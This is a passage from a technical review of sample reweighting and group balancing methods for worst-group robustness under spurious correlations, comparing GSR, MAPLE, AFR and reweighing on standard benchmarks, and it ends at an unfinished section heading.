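In one dimension, the maximum-margin threshold lies halfway between the highest sample of the lower class and the lowest sample of the upper class. A larger sample usually contains more extreme values. Among 3,498 draws from a normal distribution, the largest is typically about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 2.3 among 56 draws. If one class has 3,498 samples and the other has 56, the larger class therefore extends about 1.3 standard deviations further towards the smaller one. This shifts the threshold about 0.65 standard deviations from the centre towards the smaller class, which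 raises that class's error. Keeping only 56 samples of each class moves the threshold back near the centre.

This depends on the tails of the distribution. Points drawn from a uniform distribution can't fall beyond its edges, and both large and small samples will include points close to them. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that removing data has no reliable advantage in this case.

The boundary tilts instead of shifting when the groups inside each class are unequal. Their model has four identical clouds of points, separated by the label along one direction and by the spurious attribute along another. Minority samples lie closer to a tilted boundary than majority samples, by up to twice the distance that the attribute moves a cloud's centre. But if the extremes of the majority groups reach further than that, all the samples nearest the boundary come from majority groups. The boundary then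 tends to the one that training would find without the minority samples.

This condition is hard to meet. For normally distributed clouds of 3,498 and 56 samples, it holds only if the attribute moves the centres by at most about 0.65 standard deviations. A background that strongly affects the features would not meet it, though the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also fitted linear classifiers to the four main directions of variation in a network's last-layer features. Balancing the data by removing examples raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. They did not include reweighting in this comparison, so the gain could come from balance itself rather than from removing examples. As evidence about tails, they note that the features' distributions don't look uniform, and they claim only that the mechanism might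 contribute.

### Accuracy that falls during training

The gain from balancing can disappear as training continues. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues fine-tuned large pretrained networks with balanced classes and no early stopping. On CelebA and CivilComments, when they balanced the classes by repeating samples or weighting the loss, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training and ended no better than with unbalanced classes. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the smallest group in the smaller class, because its samples are repeated most often or weighted most heavily.

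Balancing the classes by removing images avoided the collapse on CelebA but did worse than the other methods on Waterbirds. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the Waterbirds result to the small group of landbirds on water. Landbirds are the larger class, so removal cuts this group from 184 images to about 56.

They describe the problem as a fall in the share of data that are landbirds on water, but removal and repetition both give this group about 2.5% of the weight on average, so its share can't explain why removal does worse. The two methods differ in the number of distinct images they use. On CelebA, each group's total weight is again the same under all three methods, but removal discards no blond men.

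LaBonte and colleagues propose combining the two methods. They first remove samples at random from the larger class until the classes reach a chosen ratio, such as 2:1, and then sample the classes equally often. This keeps more of the larger class than cutting it to the size of the smaller one, and repeats samples from the smaller class less than equal sampling alone.

The mixture reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on Waterbirds with a 2:1 ratio and 77.6% on CivilComments with a 3:1 ratio. It beat all three standard methods on both datasets, but on CelebA full removal was best, at 74.1%. The lead on Waterbirds is small, since repetition alone reached 79.9% and an accuracy near 80% on 642 test images has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Choosing the method by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, led to the same choices on all three datasets.

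Their results also limit what one can conclude from the work on model size. Larger pretrained networks generally did better on the worst group when the classes were suitably balanced, by up to 12 points among networks that fitted every training sample. Pretraining could account for this difference, because in the theory of Zhai and colleagues the final model depends on the training samples and the starting point, and pretraining provides a better starting point.

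### Restoring the effect with a penalty or early stopping

A penalty on the parameters stops them from growing, so the shift of $\ln w$ stays large relative to the margins. Byrd and Lipton found that a squared penalty restored some of the effect of the sample weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training but doesn't limit the size of the parameters, did not restore it. For reasons they could not explain exactly, the sample weights still had an effect in a residual network after 1,000 passes, but only with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network.

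The effect of a weight then depends on the penalty. In the example with two samples, the same weights put the threshold at 0.29 when the penalty holds the slope at 10, and at 0.40 when a weaker penalty lets it reach 20. Byrd and Lipton object that it is unclear how to choose a penalty that gives the intended weighting. In practice people tune both the weights and the penalty on validation data with group labels, which may be why Idrissi and colleagues found repetition nearly as good as removal.

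Stopping early also keeps the parameters small. LaBonte and colleagues report that a well-chosen stopping point seems to lessen the collapse. Zhai and colleagues are more sceptical. They cite large comparisons on real applications in which reweighting methods did not significantly improve on standard training, even with early stopping.

### Held-out data for the last layer

A network that has fitted its training set classifies those samples correctly, so a new last layer fitted to the same samples can also reach almost zero loss. The network gets some held-out samples wrong, so a new last layer fitted to those samples may have to trade some errors against others, and the sample weights can matter again.

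Freezing the features doesn't guarantee that sample weights will keep affecting the model. The Waterbirds experiment in which large reweighted models failed used frozen features and a linear classifier. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last layer, and the usual Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images. With more features than images, a linear classifier can normally fit every label. The regularization penalty then keeps the sample weights relevant, so a comparison of sample weightings on a last layer should report how strong the penalty was and how well the classifier fitted its data.

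### Changing the loss

Wang and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the exponential tail of the usual losses, not in the size of the model. They replace it with a loss that falls more slowly, like $1/m^{\alpha}$ for large margins. Scaling up the parameters then divides every sample's loss by the same factor, so the weights keep their relative influence. Training on separable data tends to the direction that minimises

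$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{m_i^{\alpha}}$$

among parameters of fixed length, and this depends on the weights. In the example with two samples and $\alpha=1$, the best threshold in the tail is $1/(1+\sqrt{62.5})\approx 0.11$ at every slope.

The weights that work best with this loss give the minority class more total weight than the majority class. Wang and colleagues study two-class data with very many features, where the larger class has $\tau$ times as many samples, and test on equal numbers of each class. Equal total weights would require multiplying each minority sample's loss by $\tau$, but their guarantee of low test error for $\alpha=1$ requires a factor close to $\tau^3$. If $\tau=10$, the minority class gets about 99% of the total weight.

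The cube comes from how the weights affect each sample's contribution to $\theta$. With so many features, the samples are nearly perpendicular, so each sample's margin is proportional to its own contribution. Minimising the sum above then makes that contribution proportional to the cube root of the sample's weight. For the two classes to contribute equally overall, each minority sample must contribute $\tau$ times as much as a majority sample, so its weight must be $\tau^3$ times as large.

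In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8. In neural network experiments on CelebA and on an imbalanced set of small images, the new loss with reweighting consistently had higher test accuracy than cross-entropy with reweighting, by up to 9%.

Another option is to leave the loss weights alone and require larger margins on minority samples. *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (Lai and Muthukumar, 2024) studies a linear model that fits every sample exactly, but with a larger target value for the minority group. This changes the model even at zero training loss, because the targets are different. Adding a constant to the scores, however, amounts to the same fixed shift as a sample weight, and its effect fades as the margins grow.

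In a simulation with 190 majority and 10 minority samples, Lai and Muthukumar raised the minority targets step by step. Worst-group error fell until each minority target was 19 times the majority one, and beyond that the majority became the worst group. At a ratio of 19, the targets in each group have the same sum. Worst-group error in this symmetric example was therefore lowest when the groups were balanced, but the balance was in their targets, not their loss weights. Larger minority targets also lowered average accuracy.

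These results come from models with far more features than samples. Lai and Muthukumar's result requires fewer features than Wang and colleagues' does, but the number of features must still grow faster than the square of the number of samples. Even ignoring the constants in that condition, 2,048 features would be enough for only about 45 images.

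## Learning a weight for every sample

Balancing by reweighting gives all samples in a group the same weight, and so does the method of Holstege and colleagues, which optimises the weights. Group-robust Sample Reweighting (GSR), introduced by Qiao and colleagues, gives each sample its own weight. It requires group labels for the validation data and for a separate target set that guides the choice of weights, but not for the training samples.

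GSR looks for sample weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_{w}\;\max_g\;L_g^{\text{tar}}\bigl(\theta^*(w)\bigr)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(w)=\arg\min_\theta \hat R(w,\theta),$$

and $L_g^{\text{tar}}$ is the average loss on group $g$ in the target set. The inner problem is ordinary weighted training. The outer problem is to find the weights that make the trained model's worst-group loss on the target set as low as possible. The target samples never enter the training loss, so they affect the model only through the weights.

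### The algorithm

Qiao and colleagues hold out a random 10% of the training set and train the whole network on the other 90%, weighting every example equally and without early stopping. They then freeze the features. They split the usual validation set in half, using one half as the target set and the other for model selection. On Waterbirds, this leaves 479 held-out training images and 600 target images.

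Every held-out sample starts with the same weight. GSR then repeats these steps 50 or 100 times:

1. Fit the last layer to the held-out samples with their current weights and a squared penalty on the coefficients.
2. Measure the loss of each group in the target set.
3. Multiply each group's importance $\gamma_g$ by $e^{L_g^{\text{tar}}/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a tuned constant, and rescale the $\gamma_g$ to sum to one.
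4. For each held-out sample, calculate how a small increase in its weight would change each group's target loss. This is the sample's influence on the group. Average the influences over the groups, weighted by $\gamma_g$.
5. Subtract a multiple of this average from the sample's weight, set any negative weights to zero, and rescale the weights to sum to one.

Qiao and colleagues keep whichever of the fitted last layers has the best worst-group accuracy on the validation half. The second stage takes five to fifteen minutes on one consumer graphics card.

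The importances $\gamma_g$ follow the same rule as the weights in group DRO, but they apply to groups in the target set. The group totals $W_g$ of the held-out samples are a by-product of step 5, and no step pushes them towards or away from equality.

Because GSR learns one weight per sample, it can overfit the target set without ever training on it. On Waterbirds, it adjusts 479 weights to fit 600 target images, of which only about 67 show waterbirds on land. Qiao and colleagues found on CelebA that overfitting occurs easily if the same data serve as both the target set and the validation set.

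### How a sample's weight affects a group's loss

When the last layer has converged, the gradient of the weighted training objective is zero. Raising the weight of sample $i$ slightly adds a little of that sample's own gradient, $\nabla\ell_i$, and the parameters move until the total is zero again. To first order, they move by $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$ per unit of added weight, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the objective. The chain rule then gives the influence,

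$$\frac{dL_g^{\text{tar}}}{dw_i}=-\,\nabla L_g^{\text{tar}}(\theta^*)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta^*).$$

The factor $\nabla\ell_i$ describes how sample $i$ changes the classifier. For a linear layer with two classes, it is the sample's feature vector multiplied by the difference between the predicted probability and the label. It is therefore close to zero for any sample the classifier confidently gets right, whatever the sample's group. In *GradTune*, Kenfack et al. (2025) found that networks with standard training have larger gradients on held-out minority samples, which gives those samples more influence.

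The inverse Hessian turns the pull into a movement of the parameters. A given pull moves them less where the objective curves more steeply. The factor $\nabla L_g^{\text{tar}}$ then turns the movement into a change in the group's loss. If the result is negative, more weight on the sample would lower that loss, so GSR raises the weight.

The sample's own weight doesn't appear in the formula, although it affects $\theta^*$ and $H$. A sample whose weight has dropped to zero can therefore regain weight later.

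The earlier example, with losses $t^2$ for group A and $(t-1)^2+0.2$ for group B, shows one update when each group is a single sample. With equal weights, training gives $t=0.5$, the Hessian is 2, and the slopes are 1 for A and −1 for B. B's weight has an influence of −0.5 on B's loss, and A's weight has an influence of +0.5. If the update uses only B's loss, which is the higher of the two, a step of 0.2 changes the weights to 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A, the best weights in this example.

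### MAPLE

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning*, had already used this two-level approach for whole networks. Their method, MAPLE, retrains the network after each change to the sample weights. Differentiating through an entire training run would cost too much, so MAPLE considers only the last training step. Up to a constant factor, its gradient is

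$$\frac{dL^{\text{tar}}}{dw_i}\approx-\,\nabla L^{\text{tar}}(\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta).$$

This is the same formula without the Hessian, as if the objective curved equally in every direction. Leaving out the Hessian can reverse the sign. Suppose the target gradient is (1, 1) and the sample gradient is (−1, 0.5). MAPLE's formula gives +0.5, so the sample would lose weight. If the curvature is 10 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second, the full formula gives −0.9, and the sample should gain weight. Changing the sample's weight barely moves the parameters in the first direction, where the sample does harm, but moves them more in the second, where it helps.

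On Waterbirds and CelebA, MAPLE's outer objective is the average loss over the worst 20% of validation samples, so it doesn't use groups. Zhou and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 91.7% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA. Weights they found with a small network also worked in a larger one. On Waterbirds, the smaller network reached 91.2% and the larger one 91.6%. The weights therefore seem to reflect the data more than the details of one network.

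Zhou and colleagues argue that searching over weights overfits less than searching over network parameters, because there are far fewer weights. Their supporting theorem bounds the error by a term that grows with the number of possible weightings and shrinks with the size of the validation set. But if each training sample can have even two different weights, and there are more training than validation samples, this term exceeds the whole range of the risk, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Qiao and colleagues did find overfitting.

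MAPLE is also an earlier source for the claim that groups need not have equal total weight. On CelebA, it gave blond men and dark-haired men about 20% of the weight each, and the two groups of women about 30% each. Zhou and colleagues cite both these unequal totals and the variation of weights within groups as reasons why MAPLE did better than balanced weights, which scored 83.3%. They ran no experiment to separate the two effects.

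### Results on the four benchmarks

These accuracies, in percent, are from Qiao and colleagues, with worst-group accuracy first and mean accuracy in brackets. "Balanced sampling" is the group-balanced sampling of Idrissi and colleagues, also called RWG. The table gives no mean accuracies for it. "GSR without Hessian" is GSR with MAPLE's formula in step 4.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
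|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSR | 92.9 (94.9) | 87.0 (90.9) | 71.7 (85.9) | 78.5 (79.8) |
| GSR without Hessian | 87.5 (97.7) | 86.3 (91.5) | 68.9 (89.1) | 74.7 (80.6) |
| MAPLE | 91.7 (92.9) | 88.0 (89.0) | 64.1 (89.7) | 72.7 (77.2) |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.9 (94.2) | 88.3 (91.3) | 70.1 (87.2) | 74.7 (82.1) |
| Group DRO | 91.4 (93.5) | 88.9 (92.9) | 70.0 (89.9) | 77.7 (81.4) |
| Balanced sampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 | 69.6 |

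GSR's worst-group accuracy averages 82.5% over the four datasets, compared with 81.5% for deep feature reweighting, 82.0% for group DRO and 78.4% for balanced sampling. Almost all of its lead over deep feature reweighting comes from MultiNLI, where it is 3.8 points ahead. Its lead on the other three datasets averages 0.1 points.

GSR and balanced sampling are tied on CivilComments. Qiao and colleagues describe GSR as state of the art there, but balanced sampling scores 0.3 points higher in their table, a difference well within the variation between runs.

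All five runs behind each GSR figure used the same 90%/10% split of the training set, so their spread understates the uncertainty. On Waterbirds, the spread is 0.0 points, although sampling error alone is about one point.

GSR has lower mean accuracy than deep feature reweighting on every dataset except Waterbirds. On MultiNLI, it gains 3.8 points in worst-group accuracy but loses 2.3 points in mean accuracy. Its worst-group accuracy there is 1.3 points below its mean, compared with 7.4 points for deep feature reweighting. This small gap is consistent with the min-max theory, under which the groups have equal losses.

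The comparison with and without the Hessian is the cleanest in the table, since both versions use the same features and held-out data. Using the Hessian improved worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, by 0.7 to 5.4 points. But the version without it had higher mean accuracy on all four, so it may just have stayed closer to standard training.

### Are the unequal group totals responsible?

GSR's group totals remained unequal on all four datasets. Qiao and colleagues conclude that "better-performing models are not necessarily trained with equally weighted groups". Their results support the claim that a model can reach high worst-group accuracy with unequal totals. The held-out data have the same group imbalance as the training set, and Hill and colleagues found that unweighted retraining on such data brings no improvement. GSR's improvement over standard training therefore probably comes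 from the learned weights.

It's harder to show that unequal totals do as well as equal ones would. The figures for deep feature reweighting, group DRO and balanced sampling match those in earlier papers, so Qiao and colleagues seem to have quoted them instead of rerunning the methods. Balanced sampling and group DRO also train the whole network, while GSR adjusts only the last layer.

Deep feature reweighting is the closest comparison to GSR, but it fits the last layer to balanced subsets of the validation data, while GSR fits it to held-out training data. The held-out data should include only about six waterbirds on land for Waterbirds, and it includes 20,617 sentence pairs for MultiNLI. A difference in accuracy between the two methods could therefore come from the data instead of the sample weights.

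The features may differ too. Qiao and colleagues trained their networks with almost the same settings as Kirichenko and colleagues, but changed some for MultiNLI and CivilComments, the two datasets on which GSR is ahead.

Two further experiments suggest that different features are not the whole explanation. On MetaShift, a set of photographs in which cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, GSR and deep feature reweighting used the same features. GSR's worst-group accuracy was 78.2%, though it varied by four points between runs, and deep feature reweighting's was 71.4%.

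In the other experiment, Qiao and colleagues removed the minority groups from the data used to learn the features, then retrained the last layer with each method. On MultiNLI, GSR scored 74.2% and deep feature reweighting scored 66.9%. On Waterbirds, GSR scored 87.8% and deep feature reweighting scored 89.1%. GSR's advantage on MultiNLI therefore seems real, although the two methods still fitted the last layer to different samples.

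#### Weights within groups

GSR also varies the weights within each group. Some minority samples get very large weights and others much smaller ones, while many majority samples end up with weights near zero. The five most heavily weighted Waterbirds images all came from minority groups. One of them has a background that mixes land and water, so its group label is debatable. A method that gives every image in a group the same weight can't favour the most useful ones.

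Separating the two effects would require four weightings of the same held-out samples, with the same features and the same tuning:

| | Equal weights within each group | Learned weights within each group |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal group totals** | Standard balancing | GSR's weights, rescaled to equal totals |
| **Learned group totals** | GSR's totals, shared equally | GSR |

Qiao and colleagues report only the bottom-right cell. If GSR's weights were rescaled so that every group had the same total, and worst-group accuracy did not change, the gain would come from the choice of samples within groups. A stricter test would optimise the sample weights again while keeping the group totals equal, because the best weights may depend on the totals. Holstege and colleagues optimised one weight per group, so they in effect compared the two cells on the left.

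A weighting with equal group totals might produce the same classifier that GSR learns. On CelebA, a given last layer is optimal for any set of weights that satisfies about 2,049 equations, one for each feature and one for the constant term. The held-out set has 16,277 weights. If enough of them are above zero, many different weightings produce exactly the same classifier, and their group totals can differ. Which of these weightings GSR finds depends partly on its starting weights, which are equal. On Waterbirds there are more equations than samples, so the classifier normally determines the weights.

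### Mislabelled samples

Qiao and colleagues also randomly changed up to 40% of the class labels in the held-out set, but not in the target or validation sets. GSR's worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. On Waterbirds, GSR gave almost all mislabelled minority images weights close to zero, effectively removing them.

With two classes, changing a sample's label reverses the direction of its gradient in the influence formula. An image that would have lowered a group's target loss with the right label therefore raises that loss with the wrong one, so GSR cuts its weight.

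Balancing by group would also work poorly on this data. The Waterbirds held-out set has about 350 landbirds on land. If 40% of them have the wrong label, about 140 are labelled as waterbirds on land, a group with only about three correctly labelled images. Balancing the groups by these labels would give this group a quarter of the total weight, nearly all of it on mislabelled images. Changing the group's total weight would not help, because it would raise or lower the weight of the genuine and mislabelled images together. The experiment is therefore good evidence for weighting samples individually, but it provides little evidence about whether group totals should be equal.

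GSR's robustness to label noise also depends on correct labels in the rest of the data. The noise affected only the held-out 10%, so the network learned its features from correct labels, and the target set's labels were correct too. Deep feature reweighting would not have been affected by this noise, since it fits its last layer to validation data. Qiao and colleagues conclude that a limited labelling budget is best spent on the quality of the target set.

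### Retraining the whole network

Qiao and colleagues tested whether sample weights work better when the features can change. They used images of six handwritten digits in two classes, with colour as the spurious attribute, and a network of only about 5,000 parameters. The last column gives the total time relative to standard training:

| Method | Worst group | Mean | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
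| Standard training | 81.2 | 97.7 | 1 |
| Last layer, without Hessian | 91.1 | 96.2 | 1.2 |
| Last layer, with Hessian (GSR) | 91.2 | 95.4 | 1.2 |
| Whole network, without Hessian | 91.9 | 96.9 | 10.5 |
| Whole network, rough estimate of the Hessian | 80.2 | 97.6 | 11 |
| Whole network, with Hessian | 94.1 | 96.0 | 100 |

Retraining the whole network with the Hessian raised worst-group accuracy by 2.9 points over GSR, but took about 80 times as long. Using a poor estimate of the Hessian worked less well than leaving the Hessian out, and slightly less well than standard training. When retraining only the last layer, using the Hessian made almost no difference here, although it made a 5.4-point difference on Waterbirds.

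This experiment is too small to show how much the best weights depend on frozen features. Repeating it on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50 would take about two petabytes of memory to store the full Hessian. A method that avoids storing it would still take 18 hours for a single update of the weights.

### Later work

Other researchers have begun to use GSR, but no one seems to have independently replicated its benchmark results yet. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), which studies hidden subgroups in medical images, uses GSR as a baseline. Hill and colleagues cite GSR when they concede that equal group shares may not be optimal. GSR also changes the weights within groups, so it supports that point less strongly than the Holstege comparison does.

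*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) instead calculates each sample's weight using optimal transport, a technique for matching one distribution to another with the least total movement. Its weights also vary substantially within groups. On Waterbirds, the average weights in the two minority groups are 6.32 and 10.19 times those of standard training. Even if the higher figure belongs to the 56 waterbirds on land, that group gets only about 12% of the total weight, less than half of what balancing would give it.

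## How raising minority weights and lowering majority weights interact

When sample weights must sum to one, as they do in GSR, a larger share for one group means a smaller share for the rest. A majority group can therefore lose weight either because the optimisation lowered its weight directly or because the optimisation raised other groups' weights and rescaling then reduced the majority group's.

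### The effect of normalisation

The earlier example, with losses $t^2$ for group A and $(t-1)^2+0.2$ for group B, lets us separate the effect of raising the minority weight from that of lowering the majority weight. Suppose A starts with weight 0.95 and B with weight 0.05, so training ends at $t=0.05$. The slopes there are 0.1 for A and −1.9 for B, and the Hessian is 2. By the influence formula, A's weight has an influence of +0.095 on B's loss, and B's weight has an influence of −1.805.

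A gradient step of size 0.1 lowers A's weight from 0.95 to 0.9405 and raises B's from 0.05 to 0.2305. Dividing the new weights by their sum, 1.171, gives about 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B. The gradient step accounts for only 0.0095 of A's total drop of 0.147, and dividing by the sum accounts for the rest.

The gradient barely touches A because the model already fits A well. At the trained model the weighted slopes cancel, since 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.05 × 1.9. A has 19 times B's weight, so its slope is 19 times smaller. As the weights become more equal, normalisation matters less:

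| Step | A before | A after the gradient | A after normalisation | Part of A's fall due to normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.803 | 94% |
| 2 | 0.803 | 0.772 | 0.703 | 68% |
| 3 | 0.703 | 0.661 | 0.626 | 46% |
| 4 | 0.626 | 0.579 | 0.561 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.561 | 0.512 | 0.505 | 12% |

This pattern depends on having a single weight for each group. Suppose instead that A consists of 95 identical samples and B of 5, each with its own weight of 0.01. GSR also starts with equal sample weights. The influences are the same as before, but A's 95 decreases now cancel B's 5 increases, since 95 × 0.095 = 5 × 1.805. The weights therefore still sum to one, and all of the fall in A's weight comes from the gradient.

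The same holds for any set of equal sample weights if there is no penalty on the parameters. Multiplying all the weights by a common factor then doesn't change the model, so the influences, each multiplied by its sample's current weight, must sum to zero. Later in the optimisation, when the most helpful samples have the largest weights, the raw sum tends to drop below one. Normalisation then raises every weight, including those of majority samples. GSR also sets negative weights to zero, which counteracts this effect by increasing the sum.

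With more than two groups, normalisation can also unintentionally shrink a minority group's share of the weight. Suppose someone multiplies the loss on waterbirds on land by 20 and changes nothing else. That group's share rises from 1.2% to 19.1%. The share of landbirds on land falls from 73.0% to 59.7%, but the share of landbirds on water, the other minority group, also falls, from 3.8% to 3.1%. A group's share rises only if its raw weight grows by a larger factor than the total weight.

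### When the size of the weights matters

If the loss has no penalty and training reaches the minimum, only the ratios between the weights matter. Tripling a minority group's weight gives the same model as cutting the majority's weight to a third.

A penalty changes this. Multiplying every weight by $c$ gives

$$\sum_i c\,w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2=c\left(\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{c}\lVert\theta\rVert^2\right),$$

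which has the same minimum as the original weights with a penalty $c$ times weaker.

Add a penalty of $0.5\,t^2$ to the two-group example, and let both groups start with a weight of 0.5. Training then ends at $t=0.33$. There are two ways to make B's weight 1.5 times A's:

| Change | Weight on A | Weight on B | $t$ without penalty | $t$ with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
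| Lower A | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Either, then normalise | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Raising the minority weights moves the model further than lowering the majority weights, because it also gives the data more influence relative to the penalty. Normalising the weights removes this difference. Qiao and colleagues normalise them at every step to stabilise training, which also keeps the penalty's relative strength fixed. Without normalisation, stopping gradient descent after a set number of steps has a similar effect to a penalty, because larger weights make each step longer.

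### Removing the correlation without equalising the groups

One ratio is enough to describe the weighting of two groups, but the four Waterbirds groups require three numbers: the share of waterbirds, the share of water backgrounds, and the strength of the association between bird type and background. One way to measure this association is the odds ratio, which is the product of the two majority groups' total weights divided by the product of the two minority groups' total weights. The odds ratio is 359 under standard training. When it is 1, the background gives no information about the label in the weighted data.

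Balancing the groups sets all three numbers, while removing the correlation sets only the last, the odds ratio. Multiplying the weights of both minority groups by 18.9 brings the odds ratio to 1. Dividing the weights of both majority groups by 18.9 gives the same result after normalisation, with about 38% of the weight on each landbird group and 12% on each waterbird group.

Changing the weight of a single group can also remove the correlation, but the result is much worse. Multiplying the weight of waterbirds on land by 359 and leaving the other groups alone would bring the odds ratio to 1, but those 56 images would then hold 81% of the total weight and landbirds on water only 0.7%.

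A standard method from research on discrimination removes the tie and leaves the other two numbers as they were. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call it reweighing. Each sample with label $y$ and attribute $a$ gets the weight

$$w(y,a)=\frac{P(y)\,P(a)}{P(y,a)},$$

the share its group would have if label and attribute were independent, divided by the share it actually has.

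Their example has ten job applicants. Four of the five men were successful, but only two of the five women were. The weights are 1.5 for each successful woman, 0.67 for each unsuccessful woman, 0.75 for each successful man and 2 for the unsuccessful man. After weighting, 60% of each sex is successful, the same as the overall rate in the original data. The four groups are still unequal, because each successful group has 30% of the total weight and each unsuccessful group has 20%.

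Applied to the Waterbirds training set, the formula gives:

| Group | Share, standard training | Share, reweighing | Factor, reweighing | Factor, balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 56.9% | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 19.9% | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 17.2% | 14.7 | 21.4 |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 6.0% | 0.27 | 1.13 |

Balancing slightly raises the weight of waterbirds on water, while reweighing cuts it to about a quarter of its original value, taking them from the second-largest group to the smallest. So even for a majority group, whether the weight should rise or fall depends on whether the aim is to remove the correlation or to equalise the groups. Reweighing also gives less weight than balancing to the few waterbirds on land, so its effective sample size is larger, at about 1,190 compared with 652.

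Removing the correlation does not guarantee high worst-group accuracy, partly because the classes can still be unequal. Reweighing, for example, leaves 77% of the weight on landbirds. In an idealised version of Waterbirds with four identical round clouds, unlimited data and classes three standard deviations apart, logistic regression with balanced weights misclassifies 6.7% of every group. With reweighing, it still does not use the background, but the boundary moves 0.4 standard deviations towards the waterbirds. The error rises to 13.5% in both waterbird groups and falls to 2.9% in both landbird groups.

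Kamiran and Calders wanted a classifier to give men and women favourable predictions at the same rate, with little loss of accuracy, which is a different aim from high worst-group accuracy. A classifier that labels every bird a landbird makes that prediction at the same rate on both backgrounds, but its worst-group accuracy is zero.

### Raising the weight of poorly predicted samples

Reweighing requires a background label for every training image. Qiu and colleagues' automatic feature reweighting (AFR) instead uses a network's errors to find the samples that need more weight. It follows *Just Train Twice*, an earlier method that gives more weight to samples the network gets wrong, but AFR retrains only the last layer.

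AFR trains a network in the standard way on 80% of the training set. On the other 20%, it records the probability $\hat p_i$ that the network gives to the correct label of each sample $i$, and sets the sample's weight to

$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_j}},$$

where $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of samples in class $y$. It then fits the last layer with these weights, which stay fixed, and a penalty on moving away from the original last layer. Validation data with group labels determine $\gamma$ and the strength of the penalty.

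At $\gamma=0$, AFR only balances the classes. At $\gamma=4.4$, a sample that the network gets confidently wrong has about 81 times the weight of one in the same class that it gets confidently right. The factor can be written as $e^{\gamma(1-\hat p_i)}$, which raises the weight of errors, or as $e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}$, which lowers the weight of successes. Both forms give the same weights because normalisation cancels the constant $e^\gamma$.

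On Waterbirds with $\gamma=4.4$, landbirds on land get 23% of the weight, landbirds on water 15%, and each group of waterbirds 31%. Qiu and colleagues describe this as close to balance. The odds ratio is about 1.5, so the correlation between bird type and background has almost disappeared. The remaining imbalance is mostly between the classes, with 62% of the weight on waterbirds.

With tuned settings, AFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.4%, compared with 72.6% for standard training. Two alternative formulas that also favour poorly predicted samples scored 89.3% and 89.1%, so the exact formula mattered little. The value of $\gamma$ did not need to be exact either, as accuracy was close to its best by $\gamma=6$ and stayed well above standard training up to 30. Beyond a certain point, raising $\gamma$ changes little because nearly all the weight is already on the same few badly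 predicted samples.

A fifth of the training set contains only about 11 waterbirds on land, and at $\gamma=4.4$ they together account for 31% of the weight.

#### CelebA, where balanced weights did better

On CelebA, no value of $\gamma$ made AFR's total weight per group close to equal. Blond men are the worst-predicted group and blond women the second worst, so AFR raises the weights of both. But blond women outnumber blond men by 14 to 1 according to Qiu and colleagues, and by 16.5 to 1 in the full training set.

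With $\gamma=0$, blond men get too little weight for the classifier to do well on them. With $\gamma=4$, accuracy rises for both blond groups, but blond women have so much weight that accuracy on non-blond women drops significantly. In 100-step runs without a penalty, worst-group accuracy was 75.9% at $\gamma=1$, 81.1% at 2, 72.1% at 4 and 61.0% at 8. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy varied much less with $\gamma$.

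A different formula would not solve the problem, as a rough count shows. The 20% of CelebA used for retraining contains about 277 blond men and 4,576 blond women. If the network misclassified half of these men and a tenth of these women, the errors would include about 139 men and 458 women. Even a rule that gave weight only to errors would then give the women more than three-quarters of the weight on blond people.

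Qiu and colleagues tested this by training a small neural network to choose the weights from the predicted probabilities and the correct class, with the sole objective of making the group totals equal. The network failed to equalize them on CelebA. The weights it learned also fell roughly exponentially with $\hat p_i$, as AFR's do. This suggests that AFR comes near the best balance possible without group labels, although one network's failure doesn't prove it.

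When group labels were used to give each group the same total weight, and the last layer was retrained on the same 20% of the data that automatic feature reweighting (AFR) used, worst-group accuracy reached as high as 86%, compared with 82.0% for AFR. This is the main evidence in favour of balance, because the features and the retraining data were the same and only the weights differed. It shows that not every weighting that raises minority groups and lowers majority groups does as well as a balanced one.

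The size of the advantage is less certain. The 86% is the highest value reached, while the 82.0% is an average of three tuned runs. The gap is about seven of the 180 blond men in the test set. AFR's score also varied with how the data was split, reaching 84.2% when 30% of the training set was kept for retraining.

Balanced weights also treat all samples in a group alike, whereas AFR gives more weight to those with the worst predictions. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from AFR's weighting within groups, which lowers the effective sample size and gives mislabelled photographs large weights.

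The result also doesn't show that balance is the best weighting on CelebA. AFR's totals are unequal because it cannot distinguish blond men from badly predicted blond women, so there is no reason to expect those particular totals to be good. When Holstege and colleagues multiplied the loss by the weights, optimised totals did slightly better on CelebA than balanced ones. Qiu and colleagues likewise conclude that better balance would improve AFR, but that balanced weights are not necessarily the best.

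### Removing selected majority samples

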